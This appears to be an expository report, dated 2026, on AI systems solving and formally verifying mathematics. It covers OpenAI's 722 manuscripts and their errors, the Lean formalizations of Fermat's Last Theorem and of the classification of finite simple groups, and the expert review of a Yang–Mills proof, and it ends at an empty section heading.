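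First Proof (2026) puts the computing cost at $36 for all ten of GPT-6 Astra's answers, compared with $117 for ChatGPT's in June. Thirty referees again spent two days marking, this time on up to 45 answers. The computing cost had fallen about 70% in four months, while the experts' total effort had hardly changed. But more of the answers were right, so expert time per correct answer from OpenAI's model fell from about 25 hours to about 15, on the same assumptions as before.

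Correct answers were still often hard to use. Referees found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers had a negative average score for exposition.

To reduce the number of wrong proofs that referees had to read, the organisers also scored correctness from −1 to 1 and gave zero for no answer. Siege, which Anthropic provided, withheld five answers, which saved the referees at least ten reports. But only three of the five answers it submitted were correct, a lower share than for GPT-6 Astra, which answered every problem.

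## OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts on the code-sharing site GitHub. An unreleased OpenAI model wrote them, and they covered 372 open problems. First Proof's test the same month had needed thirty referees for at most 45 answers.

OpenAI had started training the model on 28 August. By 21 September it had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem and more than 100 other long-standing questions, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. On average, each result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate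 in *On mass-produced math* that this much computing would cost $100 to $1,000.

The most celebrated result did not come from the standard procedure and probably took much more computing. It concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The zeros in question lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis puts them all on the line at 1/2. The model's 199-page paper proves that none has a real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, that none has one below 1/8. Nobody had previously cleared a band of fixed width. It follows that the number of primes up to *x* differs from the predicted number by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). (The full hypothesis, which Alpöge proved in November, lowers the exponent to 1/2.)

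Other manuscripts also make progress on a problem without solving it. One well-known problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Seven colours are enough, and mathematicians have known since 2018 that four are too few. A manuscript listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) rules out five, so the answer must be six or seven.

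### A yield of about 9%

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The yield was therefore 372 ÷ 4,000, or 9.3%. Leech and colleagues report the share of the 372 that OpenAI counted as full solutions and as special cases, which gives these approximate numbers:

| Outcome | Problems | Share of 4,000 |
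|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 234 | 5.9% |
| Special cases only | 100 | 2.5% |
| Other progress | 37 | 0.9% |
| No published result | 3,628 | 90.7% |

In March Tao had put the success rate on any given problem at 1% or 2%. He was counting solutions, whereas OpenAI's 9.3% includes partial results such as the one on colouring the plane. If only full solutions count, OpenAI's rate was still about three to six times as high as Tao's. But Tao was talking about the Erdős problems, and OpenAI's list covered most areas of mathematics, so the two lists may have differed widely in how many of their problems a model could solve.

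OpenAI's 372 is also an early count, from the day of release. The manuscripts can have incomplete citations, as Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) point out in *oai-math-revised*, so some of the results may turn out to be less new than they look. DeepMind's count of new solutions to Erdős problems fell from nine to five on closer examination.

A comparison with OpenAI's own earlier work would be fairer, but there is little evidence to base it on. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an internal version of Astra. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, repeated a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems to get them, which would be a success rate of 2%. Leech and colleagues, however, mention a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The difference probably reflects the choice of problems as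 well as the quality of the models.

The cost estimate of $100 to $1,000 covers only the successful attempts. If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, OpenAI paid for about 11 attempts per result and 17 per full solution, so a full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000. That range includes the roughly $10,000 per solution in Adamczewski and Bloom's test, but some of OpenAI's problems were far more famous. Good ideas for hard problems had become cheap compared with a mathematician's salary, but their cost was still not "almost zero".

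### Three papers withdrawn in a day

OpenAI warned readers that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", and it withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. One of the three, on a special case of the Hodge conjecture, is dated 18 September, so OpenAI had more than two weeks to find the problem before publication. Lean would have rejected the faulty step if somebody had formalized it.

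An error can spread like this because the manuscripts build on one another. Another manuscript extends a 1970 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The new paper proves the same for solutions in fractions. It is 62 pages long and depends on two other results from the release. If each of the three papers had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all three were right would be 0.95³, or about 86%.

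By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 manuscripts. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in research at this level. Within four days, 17 of the 722 manuscripts (2.4%) had needed repair or withdrawal. The true share with errors may well be higher, because people had barely begun to read the manuscripts. The day after the release, the computer scientist Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet.

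### Who checked the rest

After the withdrawals, 719 manuscripts remained, and OpenAI said it had formalized 300 main results in Lean, or about 42%, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). The company promised to add more. In November the Xena Project, a blog about formalizing mathematics, put the share at about 45% in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. This is the firmest measure of how much of the release had been confirmed by then. About 395 manuscripts still had no Lean code, so checking them depended on people willing to read them.

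Lean cannot check that a formal statement matches the intended one, so people still had to compare the two for each formalized result. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements matched. How long the comparison takes depends on the statement. The one for the 199-page paper on the zeta function is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematical library, so a specialist can read it in minutes. Somebody outside OpenAI had also rerun Lean's check. For this paper, Lean reduced the time needed for checking from weeks or months to less than an hour.

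The manuscripts without code offered no such shortcut. In the First Proof test, referees may have spent about 12 hours on each answer, for questions whose human proofs were at most eight pages long. At an hour and a half per page, the 62-page paper on equations would take 93 hours. The model used an average of three hours of computing per result, but even if all 395 manuscripts without code were as short as the First Proof proofs, one expert would need about 4,700 hours to read them, or more than two years of full-time work.

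OpenAI promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on major results produced by AI, but it did not pay for most of this reading. Volunteers started to organise the work on 24 October, eighteen days after the release. In a guest post on Tao's blog, Nellore and colleagues announced a site for improving the manuscripts. They invited students, professors and enthusiasts to revise the write-ups, and asked for reviewers in each area of mathematics.

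### The Fourier transform and multiplication

Two of the manuscripts are about operations that computers perform constantly. A Fourier transform takes *n* numbers, such as samples of a sound, and computes how strongly each of *n* frequencies is present. Every output depends on every input, so the obvious method takes about *n*² operations. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, which takes about *n* log *n*, and for the next sixty years no one found a method whose operation count grew more slowly.

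Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers has a similar history. The method taught in school takes about *n*² steps, and the fastest methods rely on Fourier transforms. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reduced the number of steps to about *n* log *n* only in 2019. In an October note on OpenAI's algorithm, Harvey recalls that experts widely believed no method could be faster.

OpenAI's manuscript on multiplication carries the date 23 September and the one on the Fourier transform 25 September. The company published both on 6 October. Aaronson gives the new running time as *n* (log *n*)^0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". The table shows what that means for a list of 2²⁰ numbers, or about a million, leaving out the constant factors that a real program would add:

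| Method | Rate | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | *n*² | 1.1 trillion |
| Cooley and Tukey, 1965 | *n* log *n* | 21 million |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | *n* (log *n*)^0.9999999999999 | 21 million, minus 0.000006 |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | *n* √(log *n*) | 4.7 million |

The October algorithm saves about six millionths of one operation, and Aaronson did not expect anyone to use it. He was excited because it showed that *n* log *n* is not a limit, which left open how far below it algorithms could go.

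OpenAI answered that on 24 November, seven weeks after the release. It proved that the Fourier transform can be computed in about *n* √(log *n*) operations and that no method can use fewer. The theorem applies to linear circuits, the standard model for this problem, in which a method may only add numbers and multiply them by fixed constants. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, reports that the proof comes with a version checked in Lean.

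The November theorem confirms that the Fourier transform can beat *n* log *n*, and by far more than the October manuscript had shown. OpenAI produced the confirmation, but outsiders can run Lean on the code without trusting the company. The theorem does not confirm the multiplication result, because a linear circuit adds exact numbers of any length in one operation, whereas the work of multiplication has to be counted on every digit.

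In this case, a stronger, computer-checked theorem appeared before slow refereeing could have finished. Checking correctness was not much of a bottleneck, because the same kind of system that generated the idea could also write the formal proof.

### The reception

The day after the release, Tao's blog carried a guest post opposing it, the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026). The group first objected that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." It called the release of over 700 files "a demonstration of power" rather than scholarship, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

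The association also accused OpenAI of ignoring its own advisers. OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study, whose members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, and said it had drawn on the group's advice about how to release the results. The association pointed out that the group's first statement had opened by saying that companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models. Both accounts can be true, since advisers who opposed the tests could still advise on how to publish the results. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the advisers called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

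Aaronson thought the association's position was untenable. He argued that anyone is free to solve mathematical problems, and imagined G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had requested all his strange new identities. He also thought a ban would be unenforceable once anyone with a subscription could use similar models. But he agreed that mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better. His argument about who may solve a problem is convincing, but it does not address the complaint about volume, with some 700 papers left for other people to check.

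In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) objected that nobody outside OpenAI knew the model's design, training or failure rate. He was right about the first two, but the figure of 4,000 attempted problems gives a rough failure rate. OpenAI had also published ten summaries of the model's reasoning. Leech and colleagues found that only those ten results came with their prompts, which is too few to show how the other 362 were produced.

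OpenAI had also been in a dispute over academic standards in August. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) quotes one critic, Fournier-Facio, as saying the company should be "held to the same academic standards that we are". OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of its results and would make small updates to the paper.

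The October results amazed many mathematicians. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had thought of the zeta function result as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found that the solutions to two unrelated problems used a trick of his own, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He called those solutions "deeply creative". His opinion is better evidence of their quality than general astonishment, because he knew the technique and had not thought of using it there.

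Häggström's *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event* (2026) called the release arguably the most earth-shattering event in the history of mathematics. Häggström had worked without success on some of the problems in the 1990s and early 2000s. He wrote that each of the 722 papers solved a famous open problem, which overstates the results, since OpenAI claimed full solutions to only about 234. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reported that other mathematicians worried about the effects on peer review and on graduate students.

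Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had both reactions. She had spent much of her career trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, no fast algorithm can give even a slightly better approximation than known methods do. The model proved the conjecture, and Lean checked the proof. Moshkovitz was pleased that the conjecture was true, but she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She had to ask Astra what one of the central constructions achieved, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered throughout the paper. She still thought there might be a proof based on a more natural construction.

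## Computer-checked proofs of very large theorems

OpenAI had Lean proofs for fewer than half of its October papers, so the rest had to wait for human readers to check them. That wait is less serious if proofs take little work to formalize. In March, Klowden and Tao wrote that formalizing a proof typically takes five to ten times as long as writing it, and so was too tedious to do routinely. By the end of October, AI agents had formalized two of the hardest proofs in mathematics, one in 11 days and the other in 24.

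### How Lean checks a proof

The theorem that two even numbers have an even sum, proved earlier in words, takes six lines of Lean:

```
def IsEven (k : Nat) : Prop := ∃ m, k = 2 * m

theorem even_sum (a b : Nat) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The first line defines *k* as even if it equals 2*m* for some natural number *m*. The next two lines formally state that if *a* and *b* are even, then *a* + *b* is even. The last three lines prove this by taking the numbers *m* and *n* from the assumptions and using *m* + *n* as half of *a* + *b*. Omega, a program inside Lean that handles simple arithmetic, then proves the remaining equation, *a* + *b* = 2(*m* + *n*).

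Omega is complicated enough to contain bugs, and an AI system that writes Lean code makes plenty of mistakes, but Lean's kernel checks the proofs that both produce. The kernel is a small program that applies a few rules of logic. One rule, for example, combines a proof of "if P, then Q" with a proof of P to give a proof of Q. Omega has to turn its answer into a fully explicit proof, and the kernel rejects the theorem if any step does not follow one of its rules, no matter who wrote the proof or how long it is. Only the kernel has to be correct, and it has several thousand lines of code, whereas the largest Lean proof has 43 million.

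Ordinary mathematics in Lean starts from three axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Roughly, they make two statements equal if each implies the other, and they allow one to choose an element from any nonempty collection and to treat related objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction. An author can postpone a step by writing `sorry` in its place, and Lean then flags every theorem that depends on the missing step.

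### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it in the margin of a book around 1637. Wrong proofs were plentiful long before AI. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that a prize offer in 1908 drew 621 of them in the first year. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993, but two months later a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took him a year to repair. The corrected 129-page proof came out in 1995.

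Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London leads a project to formalize the theorem in Lean, with funding from 2024 to 2029. He planned to use those five years to reduce the theorem to deep results that mathematicians already knew by the late 1980s, not to formalize the whole proof. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, started its own attempt on 7 August 2026 and had a complete proof on 17 August.

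Anthropic's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform that the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng developed with his group at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a graph of statements with the final theorem at the top. An agent can split a statement into smaller ones that together imply it, and any other agent can then take a piece that nobody has proved. Each proof is in its own file, so dozens of agents can work without overwriting one another's work.

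The kernel won't accept a proof of a false statement, but agents can waste days trying to write one. Other agents therefore usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a technical companion to the announcement, describes a false lemma that passed one of these reviews on the last morning. Another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued about.

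The only mathematics or Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Peng occasionally told the agents what to do first, for example that "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". The agents worked much faster than they had forecast. On the fifth morning, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of a major step would take one to three weeks, and they finished it that evening.

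The finished proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, more than five times as many lines as Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The agents produced about six billion tokens, the word fragments that an LLM generates. At an assumed price of $50 per million tokens, this output would cost $300,000, or about 2 cents per line of finished code. The text that the agents read would add to that. Much smaller formalizations cost far more per line in the spring. Reservoir, an online index of Lean packages, lists one from March at about $6,300 for 10,445 lines, or 60 cents a line, and one that ended in May at about $15,000 for 5,061 lines, or $3 a line.

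Cost per line is a poor measure, though, because it makes a needlessly long proof look cheap. A smaller Anthropic experiment gives a better idea of what formalization now costs other people. In three days, researchers using three personal Claude subscriptions formalized Vinogradov's theorem, that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes.

In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a second run at Fermat's Last Theorem, in which 1,000 agents worked for 28.7 hours with general-purpose tools and no researcher directing them. They used a third as many tokens as the first run and wrote a proof a seventh as long. But Anthropic first gave them the final theorem and 59 intermediate statements to prove, the definitions those statements use, and 47 lemmas that the first run had proved.

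The time fell mainly because more agents worked at once. A thousand agents running for 28.7 hours is 28,700 agent-hours, whereas 50 agents running for 11 days would be 13,200. The smaller number of tokens is better evidence that formalizing had become more efficient, but some of that reduction must come from the head start.

### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of symmetries. A cube, for example, has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same. Doing one after another has the same effect as a single rotation from the 24, and each can be undone by one of the 24. Finite groups break down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification lists all the finite simple groups, which are the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups on at least five symbols, sixteen infinite families known as groups of Lie type, and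 26 exceptions called sporadic groups.

The hard part is proving that nothing is missing from the list. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof in more than 500 articles totaling some 15,000 pages, although Scientific American reported in 2015 that some people put the total closer to 10,000. They announced in 1983 that the proof was complete. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, recounts that it still had a gap. Closing the gap took another 1,221 pages, published in 2004.

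Few people expected to see this proof in Lean soon. A student at Utrecht had formalized part of the proof that one sporadic group is simple. The resulting thesis, *Formalisation of the finite simple Conway groups in Lean*, describes itself as a tiny contribution to the whole. In a forum discussion (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024), one participant thought it would be hopeless to ask humans to formalize a proof of this length and proposed it as a standard challenge for AI. They expected it to suit AI better than Fermat's Last Theorem because the arguments need less advanced machinery.

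The company Axiom Math released a complete formalization on 26 October. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the result is about 43.1 million lines long. The agents worked from a blueprint, a plan that divided the published proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

People contributed more to this project than to the one for Fermat's Last Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, the project's website by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, credits 31 contributors, eight of them for mathematics. If all 31 worked every day of the project, they spent 744 person-days, or about three working years. But at an hour and a half per page, the rate estimated for the First Proof referees, one person would need eleven years just to read 15,000 pages carefully.

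| | Fermat, first run | Fermat, second run | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 | dozens |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | about 1.9 million | 43.1 million |
| Human direction | one researcher | none during the run | a team of up to 31 |

The formalization also turned up errors in the published proof. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong entries in tables and missing assumptions. Axiom counts 34 places where the agents had to depart noticeably from the published argument, or about one in every 440 pages.

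The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, on which the classification relies. Huxiu reports that a key claim in the proof John Walter published in 1986 fails for PSL₂(49), a group with 58,800 elements. The theorem is still true, as the mathematician Cook points out in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026). Axiom repaired the proof with the help of Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two veterans of the classification, using a new theorem that builds on Solomon's work from 1976.

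This is strong evidence that machine checking can find errors that specialists have missed. The faulty argument had been in print for forty years, in one of the most important proofs in algebra. Experts were still needed, though, and two people who had spent decades on the subject helped to repair the argument.

Buzzard said we learn nothing about mathematics from the Fermat result, because nobody seriously doubted the theorem, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. He was much more impressed by what it showed about formalization. In his comments for Anthropic, he said he expected the same techniques to find errors in the literature and reduce referees' work. They could also be used to check proofs by LLMs, a task he called "typically an extremely costly human-led process".

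### What a Lean certificate leaves open

Tao's February warning, that a formal statement may differ from the intended one, applies even to Fermat's Last Theorem, which Klowden and Tao use as their example. Fermat meant positive numbers, but Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so a careless translation is false, and Lean will accept a short proof that it is:

```
theorem not_fermat :
    ¬ ∀ a b c n : Nat, 2 < n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n :=
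  fun h => h 0 1 1 3 (by decide) (by decide)
```

The second line denies that the theorem holds for all natural numbers, and the third gives the counterexample 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean computes that both sides equal 1 and accepts the proof. The proof is valid, but it doesn't disprove Fermat's Last Theorem, because the formal statement omitted the requirement that *a*, *b* and *c* be greater than 0.

A statement can also look right but mean something else, because its meaning depends on definitions elsewhere. If somebody changed `2 * m` to `m` in the definition of an even number above, the theorem about sums would read as before, and the same proof would pass. But every number would count as even, so the theorem would be trivial. Klowden and Tao warn that somebody could, in theory, do this on purpose by subtly altering a Mathlib definition on which thousands of theorems depend.

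The classification is more exposed to this problem than Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement uses only whole numbers, powers and addition. Stating the classification requires definitions of 16 families of groups and 26 sporadic groups. If one of the families were defined so loosely that it contained every finite simple group, the theorem would become trivial and Lean would still accept the proof. So a reader has to understand all these definitions to know what Axiom has proved.

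One way to test a definition is to prove familiar facts about what it defines. In *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, Höhn (2026) constructs eight of the infinite families and fifteen of the sporadic groups, and proves that each group is simple and how many elements it has. If a formally defined group is simple and has the number of elements given in textbooks, it is very probably the right one. This would directly validate Axiom's definitions only if somebody also proved that they match Höhn's.

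An extra axiom can do more damage than a bad definition. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) states the classification of finite simple groups in Lean without its proof. To leave out proofs, van Doorn openly added an axiom that every statement is true. The axiom was convenient for stating a theorem with a 15,000-page proof, but it also proves that 0 = 1. Anyone can check for such axioms by typing `#print axioms` and the theorem's name, which makes Lean list every axiom the proof depends on.

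The checker can also have flaws. On 9 September, five days after Anthropic's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published a short, bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that exploited one. Lean's developers quickly fixed the flaw. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) notes that the proof's list of axioms revealed the exploit. The list had a fourth entry, which makes Lean trust the results of its compiler, a much bigger program than the kernel. Trail of Bits still wants more independent versions of the kernel, since a flaw in the kernel itself might not show up in the list of axioms.

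Anthropic's checks on its own proof show how an audit can deal with most of these risks. While the agents worked, Prove2Me checked each theorem only against the statements of the theorems below it. After the run, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems and built them as a single project, which would have failed if a `sorry` or a fourth axiom had remained. A separate tool, comparator, confirmed that the final statement matched a short reference file written with Mathlib's definitions alone, and ran the whole proof through the kernel again. Finally, the team checked the proof with nanoda, a kernel that other programmers had written in a different language, so a false theorem would now go undetected only if both kernels accepted it.

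A person still has to read the reference file. A contributor to the Lean forum warned in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) that such a file can contain a wrong translation of the theorem. Reading the file takes a minute for Fermat's Last Theorem, but for the classification, the reader has to be a group theorist with time to go through the definitions.

### "Merely true" proofs

In his May talk at Stanford, Tao distinguished two kinds of formalization. In what he called "merely true" formalization, the only aim is a proof that Lean accepts, however ugly or repetitive the code, and AI tools were already suitable for that. In the other kind, the code should also be elegant, readable and easy to use in other projects. Tao thought people still had to organize that work and could give AI only small, precisely defined pieces of it.

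The first Fermat proof belongs almost entirely to the "merely true" kind. About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude how the code compared with Buzzard's project, and published the answer. The code has no comments, and more than 900 of its files are longer than Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files also appear word for word in another proof file, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. Famous theorems such as Ribet's appear only in the special cases the argument needs, so mathematicians can't cite the code as a proof of the general versions.

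It is also hard to maintain. When the team moved the project to a newer version of Lean, 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files (19%) needed individual repairs. Compiling everything from scratch takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores. Mathlib could not simply take over the good parts, because its volunteers already had more than 2,600 proposed changes waiting, and they require contributors to understand anything an AI system has written for them.

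Code can still be useful if people don't read it. Buzzard concluded from the Fermat proof that AI-written formalizations are now robust enough to build on, since later parts of the proof rest on earlier ones. Anthropic's second run started from 47 of the old lemmas and produced a proof about one-seventh as long, so much of the original code was probably unnecessary. This suggests that messy code can be reused and shortened, though it doesn't make the proof easier for a person to understand.

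In May, Tao gave the example of the classification of finite simple groups. He asked his audience to imagine that an automated system processed all the papers and produced a million lines of "completely spaghetti code", from which people would learn only that the classification is true. He granted that this was better than nothing, but thought it would remove the incentive to produce a well-organised version, because mathematicians reward whoever does something first.

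Axiom did it less than six months later, with 43 times as many lines. At 1,000 lines an hour, one person would need more than twenty years to read them. But people learned more from the proof than Tao had predicted. They found out that a published argument was wrong, and they got a new theorem that replaces it. Axiom also published a paper on the repair and an interactive map of the proof, and promised a full list of errata. A group theorist can use these without opening the code. However, they are guides to the existing proof, and somebody else would still have to write the shorter, better-organised one that Tao hoped for.

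His worry about incentives had some basis even before May. In early 2024, Sidharth Hariharan and Maryna Viazovska began to formalize Viazovska's proof of the densest sphere packing in eight dimensions. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, describes how the company Math Inc. contributed to the project, then worked in secret and finished the formalization with its own AI agent. The team had wanted to understand the proof better and build a library for later work, not to settle any doubt about the theorem. They feared nobody would improve the code once the company declared the job done. Math Inc. later agreed to share the credit and promised to help clean up the code.

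The classification's history suggests that the incentive does not vanish completely. *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015) reports that in July 2015, long after the announcement of 1983, a group of mathematicians was still partway through rewriting the whole proof, even though nobody could be first to prove the theorem any more. Lyons and Solomon, who had written a 350-page overview of the proof with two others, were able to help Axiom repair it eleven years later. But this is a small group of unusually committed people, and Tao's concern was about how many others would volunteer.

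Buzzard is also continuing. According to a commenter on Hacker News (2026), he called it naive to think that Anthropic's proof had left him with nothing to do. His team writes general theorems in a form that Mathlib can accept, which the agents did not attempt. But he has a grant until 2029, so his decision is weak evidence of what unpaid volunteers will do. Axiom's proof has been public only since late October, and it may take years to see whether anyone writes a better one.

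## What experts still did when famous problems were solved

On 26 October 2026, the day Axiom released its formalization of the classification, OpenAI announced a Lean proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. Mathematicians had accepted the classification for years, so they already knew what Axiom's code should prove and whose ideas it used. The Yang–Mills proof was new, so five outside experts spent up to a month working out what its code should prove and whose ideas it used, although Lean had accepted every step before they reported.

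### The Yang–Mills problem

Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills published their theory in 1954. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), a Chinese news article, explains the idea with clocks. If everyone moves their clock forward an hour, the time differences between cities stay the same. If each city changes its clock by a different amount, a traveller from Beijing to Japan finds that the times no longer match and needs a record of how the clocks differ along the way. A quantum field has something like a clock hand at every point in space, and the record is a second field, which exerts a force.

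In electromagnetism, the particles that carry the force don't act on one another, which is why two beams of light can cross without colliding. In Yang–Mills theory, the force-carrying particles do act on one another. Physicists use a theory of this kind for the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Its predictions match experiments, but physicists get them by approximation, and nobody had shown that the complete mathematical theory they were approximating exists.

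The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official description, by Jaffe and Witten, in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, asks for proofs of two things:

- **existence**: a quantum Yang–Mills theory satisfies the standard axioms for such theories in four dimensions, three of space and one of time
- **mass gap**: the lightest particle in the theory has a mass greater than zero

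A mass gap would help explain why the strong force has such a short range. It would also answer an old objection to the theory. Yang recalled in 2019 that the 1954 calculation had seemed to predict massless charged particles, which do not exist in nature. Wolfgang Pauli had reached similar equations earlier and left them unpublished for that reason. Yang and Mills published anyway, partly because they found the theory beautiful.

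OpenAI proved existence for the "pure" theory, which has the force carriers but no quarks. It did not prove the mass gap, so it settled only half of the prize question.

### What the committee examined

OpenAI gave the proof to a group of outside "shepherds", who were to understand, verify and explain it, trace the earlier work behind it, and decide how to release it. David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force, chairs the group. The other members are Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov, Nikita Nekrasov and Arthur Jaffe, who helped write the prize problem.

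The group described its work in a series of statements. According to the one of 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, and the one Douglas and colleagues published on 25 November, the experts examined:

- whether the definitions and statements in the Lean code match the standard ones in physics and mathematics
- whether the Lean proof corresponds to the written one
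- whether the theorem amounts to what OpenAI had announced
- what earlier work the construction rests on, and whether OpenAI credited it fairly

The committee thought the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". It found that the formal theorem was "initially a bit too weak" to show that OpenAI had constructed Yang–Mills theory and not something else. The experts devised stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

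The free field, the easiest case because its particles never interact, shows how a valid proof can fall short in this way. In March, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) had checked in Lean, in *Formalization of QFT*, that the free field satisfies a version of the same axioms in four dimensions. It would therefore be enough to prove a formal theorem stating only that some quantum theory satisfies the axioms. The statement also has to include conditions that pick out Yang–Mills theory, such as Jaffe and Witten's requirement that the theory match physicists' standard predictions at very short distances.

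The committee concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. Lean does not help with this either, because it records which lemmas a proof uses but not who thought of them. An AI system can also prove a known result from scratch without citing anyone, as GPT did with Mertens's theorem. A language model that searches the literature could find some of the missing sources, but someone who knows the field still has to decide how much of the idea was already in them.

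Lean did save the experts a lot of work. The written proof is 1,147 pages long (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*). At an hour and a half per page, the rate estimated for the First Proof referees, one careful reading would take about 1,700 hours. Even if all five members had worked eight hours a day from 26 October to 25 November, their combined time would have been only 1,200 hours.

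### Whether to hold the proof back

The committee kept the proof private while it worked, and many mathematicians objected. On 27 October, theHigherGeometer quoted the advisory group that OpenAI had consulted about its October papers. The group called for immediate release, arguing that since OpenAI had finished the Lean version, there was "no scientific reason for delaying the release any further". Jaffe and Edward Witten, who wrote the official problem description, were on opposite sides, Jaffe on the committee and Witten in the advisory group.

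The committee's findings weaken the advisory group's argument, because the theorem was too weak even though the Lean code was complete. But the findings support checking more than secrecy. If other physicists had had the file, they could have looked for the same weakness and might have found it sooner.

By 25 November the committee had partly changed its mind. It still thought a short, fixed delay was useful, and compared it with the few days that preprint servers take to screen papers. But it decided that the group that applies a policy should not also set it, and asked for an open discussion, preferably run by a professional society. Until then, it would release everything as it arrived.

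It published the rest of OpenAI's material the same day, marked as unassessed. The physicists had already checked the existence proof, so the label did not apply to it. *Un théorème « un peu trop faible » au départ* (Lausson, 2026) put the label in the headline, which could give the impression that they had not accepted that proof. OpenAI had also announced a proof for the theory with quarks and another for a theory meant to underlie all of particle physics except gravity, so the committee may have much more work left than it has finished.

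### The Riemann hypothesis

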